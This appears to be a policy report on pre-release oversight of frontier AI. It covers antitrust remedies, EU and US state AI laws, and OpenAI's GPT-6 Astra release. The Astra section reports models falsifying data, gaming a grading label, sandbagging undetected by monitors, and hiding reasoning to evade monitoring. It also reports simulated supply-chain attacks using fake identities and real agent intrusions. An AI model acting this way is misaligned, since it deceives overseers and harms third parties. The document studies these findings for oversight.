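When Mehta chose remedies, he treated generative AI as part of the search market's future. Chatbots were already answering many of the questions that people used to type into search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to dominate generative AI too.

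The two sides disagreed about which products to cover. The plaintiffs proposed any product that uses generative AI, which would have included functions of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed narrower terms, which Mehta thought could exclude anything that was not a mobile app. He took the plaintiffs' definition and added a limit from Google's, so that a product counts only if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is among its principal functions.

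The definition covers future products automatically. If Google launches a new research assistant next year, it cannot require a phone manufacturer to install the assistant in order to get Google's app store, or pay the manufacturer to keep rival assistants off its phones. Contracts that pay a company to distribute the assistant can last at most one year. An image generator that answers no general questions would probably be exempt. Google does not have to notify anyone of a launch, explain how it classified the product or delay the launch for review. A rival who thinks Google has classified a product wrongly can complain to the committee or to Google's compliance officer, and Google has 30 days to resolve or reject complaints it receives.

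In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in other AI companies, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March 2025 it replaced that demand with a proposal that Google give prior notice of future AI investments. The final judgment includes neither requirement. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires notice of only some of these investments because it mainly covers purchases of voting shares. A company can invest billions of dollars in an AI developer without acquiring any votes, and Google's stake in Anthropic carried none.

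Mehta refused several larger demands. He declined to order Google to sell its Chrome browser and rejected a plan that might later have forced it to sell the Android operating system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He also refused to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, because the ban would have harmed the companies that receive the money. He did not give rivals detailed advertising data because the plaintiffs had not shown how it would increase competition.

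The judge asked whether the evidence supported each remedy and, if it did, resolved any remaining doubts in the plaintiffs' favour. This approach suits remedies for past conduct better than remedies aimed at products that do not exist yet, because there can be no evidence of how a future product has affected competition. For AI, the plaintiffs addressed this difficulty by showing that chatbots already performed some of the functions of a search engine.

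### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. The federal and state enforcers want the court to uphold the finding but stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In their October brief, the states argued that Google could otherwise keep buying default positions with the profits of its past misconduct (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

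The parties jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, but the court scheduled it for January 2027 (Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google wins on the main finding, the reporting duty would end with the rest of the judgment, possibly before Google had filed many reports. Google has also asked Mehta to suspend part of the judgment during the appeal, Tech Policy Press reported.

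### What each reviewer can do

| Event | When outsiders learn of it | What the reviewer can do | Does the event have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mellanox product | Reportedly within 90 days of Nvidia getting the information | SAMR can investigate and impose penalties | No |
| New version of ITA's software | When Google offers it to travel sites | The sites can demand a licence and take disputes to arbitration | No |
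| Another foundry purchase, under IonQ's draft order | Before the purchase | The FTC can demand documents, negotiate or sue | Yes, usually 30 days, and longer after a second request |
| Change to Google's ad auction | In a periodic report after the change | The plaintiffs can challenge the disclosure | No |
| New terms in Google's advertising contracts with rivals | Before the terms take effect | The plaintiffs can object and go to court | Yes, for at least two weeks if they go to court |
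| New Google AI product | At launch, like everyone else | The committee can investigate complaints about tying or exclusive contracts | No |

A merger is easy to delay because it happens once, on a date the parties choose months ahead, and the buyer can usually keep running its existing business in the meantime. It is also hard to undo once the two firms have combined their staff and exchanged secrets. Ferguson's worry about SkyWater was partly that IonQ's engineers could not forget a rival's design once they had seen it.

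Auction changes are almost the opposite. Google can reverse them quickly and may make many in a month, so a 30-day wait for each would nearly halt the work. A new network card falls between the two. Nvidia would release only a few a year and could not easily take back cards that customers had already installed, so a short wait would disrupt its work less than it would for auction changes and protect rivals more. However, SAMR reportedly required Nvidia only to provide information.

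## AI laws that already attach duties to a model's release

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to every developer whose models are large enough, whatever its record. The orders in the earlier sections each bind one company, usually because it broke the law or wanted to merge. As of December 2026, the European rules and California's law are already in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

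### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can fall due before a training run ends.

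A developer can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer sends it too early to include test results for a finished model.

Most large developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter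 on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to write a Framework, which describes how the signatory assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. Management must approve the Framework within four weeks of the two-week notice, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the Framework within five business days of approval, or about a week before release at the latest.

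Suppose a developer realises on 4 January 2027 that its next model will cross the threshold, and releases the model on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 18 January, approve its Framework by 15 February and give the AI Office access by 22 February. By 1 June, the Commission would have known about the model for more than four months but might have seen none of the safety results, because the document containing them is not due until that day.

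### The Model Report

That document is the Safety and Security Model Report. A signatory must complete its full risk assessment before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office the report by the time it does so. The chapter requires the report to cover:

- the model's design, training and expected uses, including any use in developing other models
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
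- the results of its tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- the techniques the company expects to use to develop the model further over the next six months

The samples let the AI Office check a small part of the company's work. If the company reports that its model failed at a hacking task, for example, an official can read some of the attempts and judge whether the model lacked the ability or the test was badly designed. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

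The company may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must still finish the assessment before release. In the meantime, it must send an interim report giving its reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in the risks, such as a new training technique that other developers could copy. In the example, the full report could arrive as late as 22 June, three weeks after release.

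The chapter also forbids a signatory to release a model unless it has found the risks acceptable. For most risks, the signatory must set measurable tiers of dangerous capability and leave a safety margin. The company chooses and applies the tiers itself, so this is an internal review like those Meta and X must do. It goes further than theirs because, after an unfavourable result, the company must hold back or restrict the model and cannot launch it until it has added safeguards and assessed it again.

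### When a report needs an update

After release, a signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. The chapter's examples include a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, a material change in how people use the model, and new research showing that the original tests were unreliable. A signatory also creates its own triggers when it lists the conditions that would defeat its reasoning. If it wrote that a model was safe because no public tool could remove its safeguards, it would have to update the report once someone published such a tool.

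If a deliberate change by the company is the trigger, the company must finish the new assessment and updated report before making the change available. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A company could therefore approve the report on Monday morning, launch the changed model that afternoon and send the report the following Monday. The 15-day allowance also covers updates, so the company seems to have up to four weeks in all to send it.

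In addition to these triggers, a signatory must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. The second exception makes sense because the new model will need its own report. But the chapter does not specify what happens if that release is then delayed by several months, so a company could avoid an update it would otherwise owe.

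### Similarly safe models and outside evaluators

A signatory must test the model itself and also have independent evaluators test it. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or otherwise, and they need adequate access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, whether the company or the evaluators run them. The two groups can work in parallel.

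There are two exceptions. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

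1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A cheaper, smaller version of a model already on sale would often qualify for the exception, but a model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index usually would not, because it would score higher on general ability. A company can also use the exception for one risk and not another. If a new model were better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at persuasion, outside evaluators might have to test only its hacking ability.

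The company must still provide a Model Report for a similarly safe model, and the report must justify that classification. But the company doesn't have to arrange outside testing, update the report every six months or publish a summary if the classification applies to every risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, but a company can also use any model that was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. This is a weakness, because such a model may never have had an assessment of this kind. The company must have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable, which gives some protection but depends on what the company has looked for. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

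### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The developers' obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks developers about their practices and suggests improvements.

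If these talks are not enough, the AI Office can demand information. It can also test a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Act sets no fixed number of days for an evaluation, but each request for access includes a deadline for the developer to provide it.

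Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the basis for the Office's other powers, since officials cannot judge compliance without knowing how a developer trained its model and what the model can do. The Commission must adopt detailed rules for evaluations. A draft of those rules would cover model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that host the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

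The strongest measure, described on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

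The wording does not clearly bar the Commission from using this power to stop a launch, and officials would often know from the two-week notice that a model was coming. But they would have to act on their own initiative, probably before receiving the Model Report. The law sets no waiting period, and a developer that hears nothing may release its model. The power looks better suited to withdrawing a model after a serious problem emerges.

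How often the AI Office can look closely also depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, and they recommended a safety unit of 100 people. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. If ten developers each launched models on ten days a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, the AI Office could receive about two reports or updates a week. Many would concern minor models, but officials would have to read enough of each to tell which ones.

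### California: a report on release day

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to ZwillGen, the report must include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, these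 larger developers must also describe the role of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The report is public, whereas signatories need only publish a summary of a Model Report, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. But a developer can post the report as it launches the model, so outsiders may have no time to react, and the law gives no official, rival or customer a right to object before release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation afterwards. Employees responsible for assessing serious risks could raise the alarm earlier, since the law protects them if they report a danger to the authorities, but their warning would not delay the launch.

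Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to explain how they consider test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. As in Europe, the company writes its own procedure and judges the result itself.

Internal deployment does not trigger the transparency report. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use. These "rolling summaries", as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls them, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Because the summaries follow a calendar, if a developer started using a powerful new model internally the day after sending one, the state might not learn of the risks for three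 months, by which time the model could be on sale.

The duty to report critical safety incidents covers models that a developer uses only internally. Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

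Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported the view that the governor was more likely to sign SB 53 because it replaced detailed engineering rules with disclosure requirements. That choice is largely why the law does little to slow releases. It also lets the state regulate a fast-moving industry without deciding which tests a model should pass.

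### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

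The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53 and dropped the ban on risky deployments, which would have let the state argue in court that a particular model should not be on the market. The remaining duties are mostly disclosure. Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier on large developers, who must publish and follow a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

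Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the software reseller Carahsoft. Like California's law, it requires a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The Illinois law adds a requirement that, from 2028, large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

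The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, contains more detail about the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

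The audit is scheduled by calendar date, so its findings can arrive long after a release. If the first auditor finished on 31 December 2028, the public would see the redacted report by 30 January 2029, about a year after the release of a model launched in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, but does not have to test the model. A company that followed every step of a poor procedure could therefore still get a clean report.

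Even so, it can compare the company's public statements with its internal records, which no official routinely does under SB 53. A developer that claims in a transparency report to have tested a model for hacking ability would know that an outsider may ask to see the tests within a year or so.

| Event | Deadline | Recipient | Power to delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has passed, or will pass, the EU threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | None |
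| New model goes on the EU market, under the code | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | No waiting period, but the Commission can ask for restriction or withdrawal |
| Deliberate change that undermines the earlier risk assessment, under the code | Assessment before the change; report usually within five business days of approval | AI Office | The same |
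| New or substantially modified frontier model in California, New York or Illinois | Before or at release | The public | None |
| Internal use of a model in California or Illinois | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | State emergency agency | None |
| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the EU code, depending on the harm; usually 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois | AI Office or state officials | None |
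| Another year passes in Illinois, from 2028 | Publication within 30 days of receiving the audit report | The public and state officials | None |

The state laws define deployment broadly. Under the Illinois text, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, so a release to one paying customer is enough. This avoids the difficulty with Microsoft's 150,000 test copies. But the definition excludes access whose *primary purpose* is research, development or evaluation. That exclusion clearly covers giving a model to a few outside testers, but its application to a "research preview" open to thousands of people would be easier to dispute.

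### What counts as a substantial modification

Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois text defines a "substantially modified" model. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies, so each company writes its own definition. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the transparency report but not a framework, so outsiders may not know what definition they use.

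An older California law on training data defines "substantial modification" as any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through further training. SB 53 does not adopt that definition. The EU's AI Act has a separate definition, but it applies to AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. The code's test is instead whether a model's capabilities, tendencies or uses have changed materially. These tests can give different results for three common kinds of change.

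Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. If a developer fine-tuned a model on contracts so that it drafted them better, the change would probably be a substantial modification under the older California definition, because performance has improved. Under SB 53, the company could reasonably say that the change has no bearing on catastrophic risk and publish nothing new. The code would treat the result as another version of the same model and require no update unless the change undermined the company's reasons for accepting the risks. If the developer instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of security flaws, it would almost certainly need an update in Europe, and a California framework that didn't count the change would be hard to defend.

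A developer can let a model work longer on each question without changing its weights, and this often improves its answers to difficult questions. The code lists an increase in the computing power used to answer questions as an example of a material change. A signatory would therefore have to reassess the model before offering the new setting, unless its original tests already covered the model working at that level. The developer has a stronger case for taking no action under California's law, which defines a frontier model by the computation used to *train* it. If the training and weights are the same, the developer can argue that it has not modified the model, even if the new setting lets the model complete a cyberattack that it could not complete before.

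Suppose a developer decides to switch off a separate program that blocks answers about breaking into computers. If the Model Report relied on that filter to show that the risk was acceptable, the developer must redo the assessment first. If the report had concluded that the model was too weak to help an attacker even without the filter, the change might not require an update. Under SB 53, the filter is arguably not part of the model, so removing it would not modify the model. If the developer instead got much the same effect for users by retraining the model to refuse less often, the weights would change, and it would be harder to claim that the model had not been modified.

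California law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, including the definition it sets there. The developer can change that definition, however, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification. A company could narrow its definition on 1 June, release an altered model without a transparency report on 2 June, and not disclose the new definition until 1 July.

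## GPT-6 Astra and the time outside testers get before a release

None of the laws in the previous section guarantees outsiders a fixed number of days with a finished model before it goes on sale, so the developer decides how long they get. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example because the company published several dated posts about its preparations and a long system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

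OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds, including High and Critical, for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as at release.

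### Four weeks from warning to rollout

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of strong test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

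| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that Astra may be Critical and pauses some work on it | 0 |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | 21 |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient | 25 |
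| 3 September | Limited rollout begins; OpenAI publishes the system card | 27 |
| 9 September | OpenAI revises the system card's account of its alignment tests | 33 |
| 28 September | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its own post on Astra | 52 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating and declared the safeguards good enough for release. The rating did not start a waiting period, so outsiders who wanted to dispute either judgment had two days before the rollout. They had known for 25 days that the rating was possible, though, and none of the laws in the previous section would have required OpenAI to warn the public that early.

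OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra gradually. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted advanced hacking work to a small group of testers for longer. A gradual rollout gives outsiders some chance to find problems before a model reaches everyone, but only if the company admits them early. Willison had not tried the model when he published his blog post *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) on launch day, so he had little to report.

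### Security work caused most of the known delay

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident slowed its development. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring.

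OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, but it described these as runs for future versions of Astra, so that delay should not count towards the time Astra itself waited. The security rules of 7 August did hold up some work on the current model. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

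OpenAI never published when it had originally planned to release Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how late it was. The 27 days between the warning and the rollout don't measure the delay, because OpenAI would have spent some of them finishing the model anyway, and part of the two-week training pause may have come before the warning.

OpenAI's documents do not describe any day on which the release waited for an outside tester. The only outside test whose length the company published took three days. Even if all other work had stopped for it, which is unlikely, it would account for a ninth of the 27 days. Most of that time would have passed without any outside testing.

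OpenAI also reviewed Astra internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the introduction of a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a new version must pass before staff can start using it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that each version then goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. This is a form of prior approval in which OpenAI is both applicant and approver. It applies to internal deployment, which most of the release-linked laws barely address. OpenAI did not publish how long either step takes.

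When OpenAI's internal monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is the opposite in a US merger review, where the companies can go ahead if regulators do not respond. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This use is continuous, and a review window would not change it.

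### What the outside testers had

The system card describes tests by several outside groups. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or sabotage the people they work for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models. Irregular tests hacking ability, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Gray Swan attacks models to find weaknesses in their defences.

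| Tester | Subject | Version of Astra | Time, as stated in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final and representative | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible |
| AISI | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, ease of monitoring | Not specified | "Limited" for the monitoring tests |
| Irregular | Offensive hacking | Not specified | Not stated |
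| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, laboratory tasks and safeguards | Pre-release versions, including one trained not to refuse requests | Not stated |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | A version with safeguards switched on | Not stated |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Ways around the safeguards | The model with its safeguards, through a special testing connection | Not stated |

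Only Apollo's entry gives the number of days the tester had. Apollo had less than a sixth of the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most tests.

Outside testing also depends on what testers can see and use. The red-teaming firms could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary customers cannot, and this let them look for weak points systematically. SecureBio used its version of Astra that did not refuse requests for practical tasks, such as rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, where Astra reached 83% of the published performance. Apollo had never been able to see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

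### What three days can and cannot establish

Automation lets testers do a lot in three days. In one test, Apollo gave Astra a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Apollo ran the test 10,000 times, it could measure a failure that occurs about once in 600 attempts, which a slower, manual test would probably have missed.

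But Apollo concluded that its results, despite the low figures, provided no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and Astra showed signs of test awareness. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be taking a test. Such awareness may make a model behave better in testing than it would at work. With more days, Apollo might have built more convincing scenarios, but it could not have been sure that Astra would treat them as real.

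Some tests also take a long time to run. OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some of the official release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. The total of 41 hours for one target is more than half of a three-day window. Testers can attack several targets at once, but a shorter run can't show what a model would do in 41 hours.

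A short test can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes the results for how capable a model is and how difficult a task it can complete. A tester who runs out of time has in effect set a low limit on computing power.

A short testing window can leave work unfinished, as AISI's research on monitoring shows. Developers often watch for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to word this reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. It also estimated that Astra could solve, without writing out any reasoning, mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in its training data. Both abilities could help a model avoid detection.

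AISI could not complete the tests that would have addressed whether Astra could use them to get past a monitor during a long task, and it made no claim about how easy Astra was to monitor overall. OpenAI's own evidence was mixed. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage in most tests. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the monitors mostly failed to notice, and the company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. That matters for outside review because a tester who measures a dangerous ability assumes that the model is trying.

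### The finding that OpenAI's own tests missed

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test that gave a model extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the test gave limited evidence about other situations, and AISI's results support that warning.

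AISI also put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to slip malicious code into software that other people would use. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and made honest contributions at first to win their trust. It attempted such an attack in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they made clearer that the internet was out of bounds. Other AI models simulated everything Astra did, so no real system was at risk.

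These figures do not establish that Astra would attack real projects. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake, and the result would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it was right about that. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card. Still, by testing a slightly different question, an outside team had found a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's most closely related test had not. This is a better argument for outside testing than the length of the testing period, because OpenAI could have repeated its own test for a month without learning anything about supply-chain attacks.

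OpenAI summarized AISI's findings in the system card, so they were available on the day the rollout began. AISI published its own post later, on 28 September, reporting that Astra conducted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The system card gives lower percentages, possibly because its summary covers particular versions of the exercise, and it does not compare Astra with Sol on this test.

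That comparison would have mattered to a customer deciding whether to switch models in early September. The main safety message at launch was that Astra was better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. This may be true of most work, since Astra did better on a wide range of OpenAI's tests. But none of the seven points in OpenAI's overview mentions the simulated supply-chain attacks, and for 25 days the public had no way of knowing that Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's tests.

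Governments have previously published test findings only after a model's release. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they were released. AISI published its report on Claude on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and its report on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after that model's release. Testers need time to check and write up their work, and a developer may want to fix a weakness before anyone describes it. A review window that ends when testing ends would therefore give the results to the developer but not necessarily to anyone else.

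### Shorter testing and OpenAI's defence of it

Complaints about the time allowed for testing predate Astra. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

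Apollo's 10,000 runs lend some support to that reply. Six months of manual testing in 2022 may well have produced less data on some questions than three days did in 2026. The reply is weaker for work that automation does not shorten much, such as inventing a new test after the first gives a puzzling result. AISI's follow-up experiments on whether Astra knew it was in a simulation are an example.

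OpenAI itself needed more time to explain its results. On 9 September, six days after the rollout began, it revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded, because it was causing confusion. Both corrections were minor, but an outside reader given a draft and a week might have caught the problems before publication.

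Security work may now take up some of the time testers get. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and on 1 October it described changes to make its testing systems more secure. OpenAI had promised in August to recommend security controls to its outside testers. Those controls are sensible, but a tester who spends two days building a safe environment for the model has lost most of a three-day window.

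If OpenAI had let Apollo begin on 7 August, Apollo's researchers could have worked for up to 27 days while OpenAI's engineers strengthened the safeguards, perhaps without delaying the release. But Apollo's researchers would have been testing an earlier version, and would still have needed some time at the end to check that their findings applied to the final one.

### Who chose the trigger, the testers and the outcome

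OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and decided that Astra met it. The decision seems cautious. Irregular found that Astra could break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding as an excuse to keep the model at High. Instead, it relied on its own experts' tests against a hardened browser and operating system, and accepted the stricter rating and the resulting delay.

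OpenAI has a lot of freedom in deciding whether a model has reached its biological threshold. It had used three tests to judge whether a model was Critical in biology, but for Astra it retired two of them and introduced three new ones. It set preliminary pass marks for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four current tests, so OpenAI kept it at High.

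OpenAI had good reasons for the change. In one of the old tests, some versions of the model had used a label that OpenAI left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI also published Astra's scores on the retired tests, which were below the old pass marks too. Still, no outsider had to agree to the new tests or the pass marks, and a company could use the same procedure to avoid a Critical rating.

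The same applies to smaller releases. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It did not run the Critical biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier biology tests. For much the same reason, the EU's code lets a company skip some work for a "similarly safe" model, but only under conditions the company cannot rewrite.

OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on Astra, acting on a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The group had read a safeguards report containing details that OpenAI considers too sensitive to publish. Outside testers contributed evidence but had no vote, and the company's documents do not mention any right for them to ask for more time.

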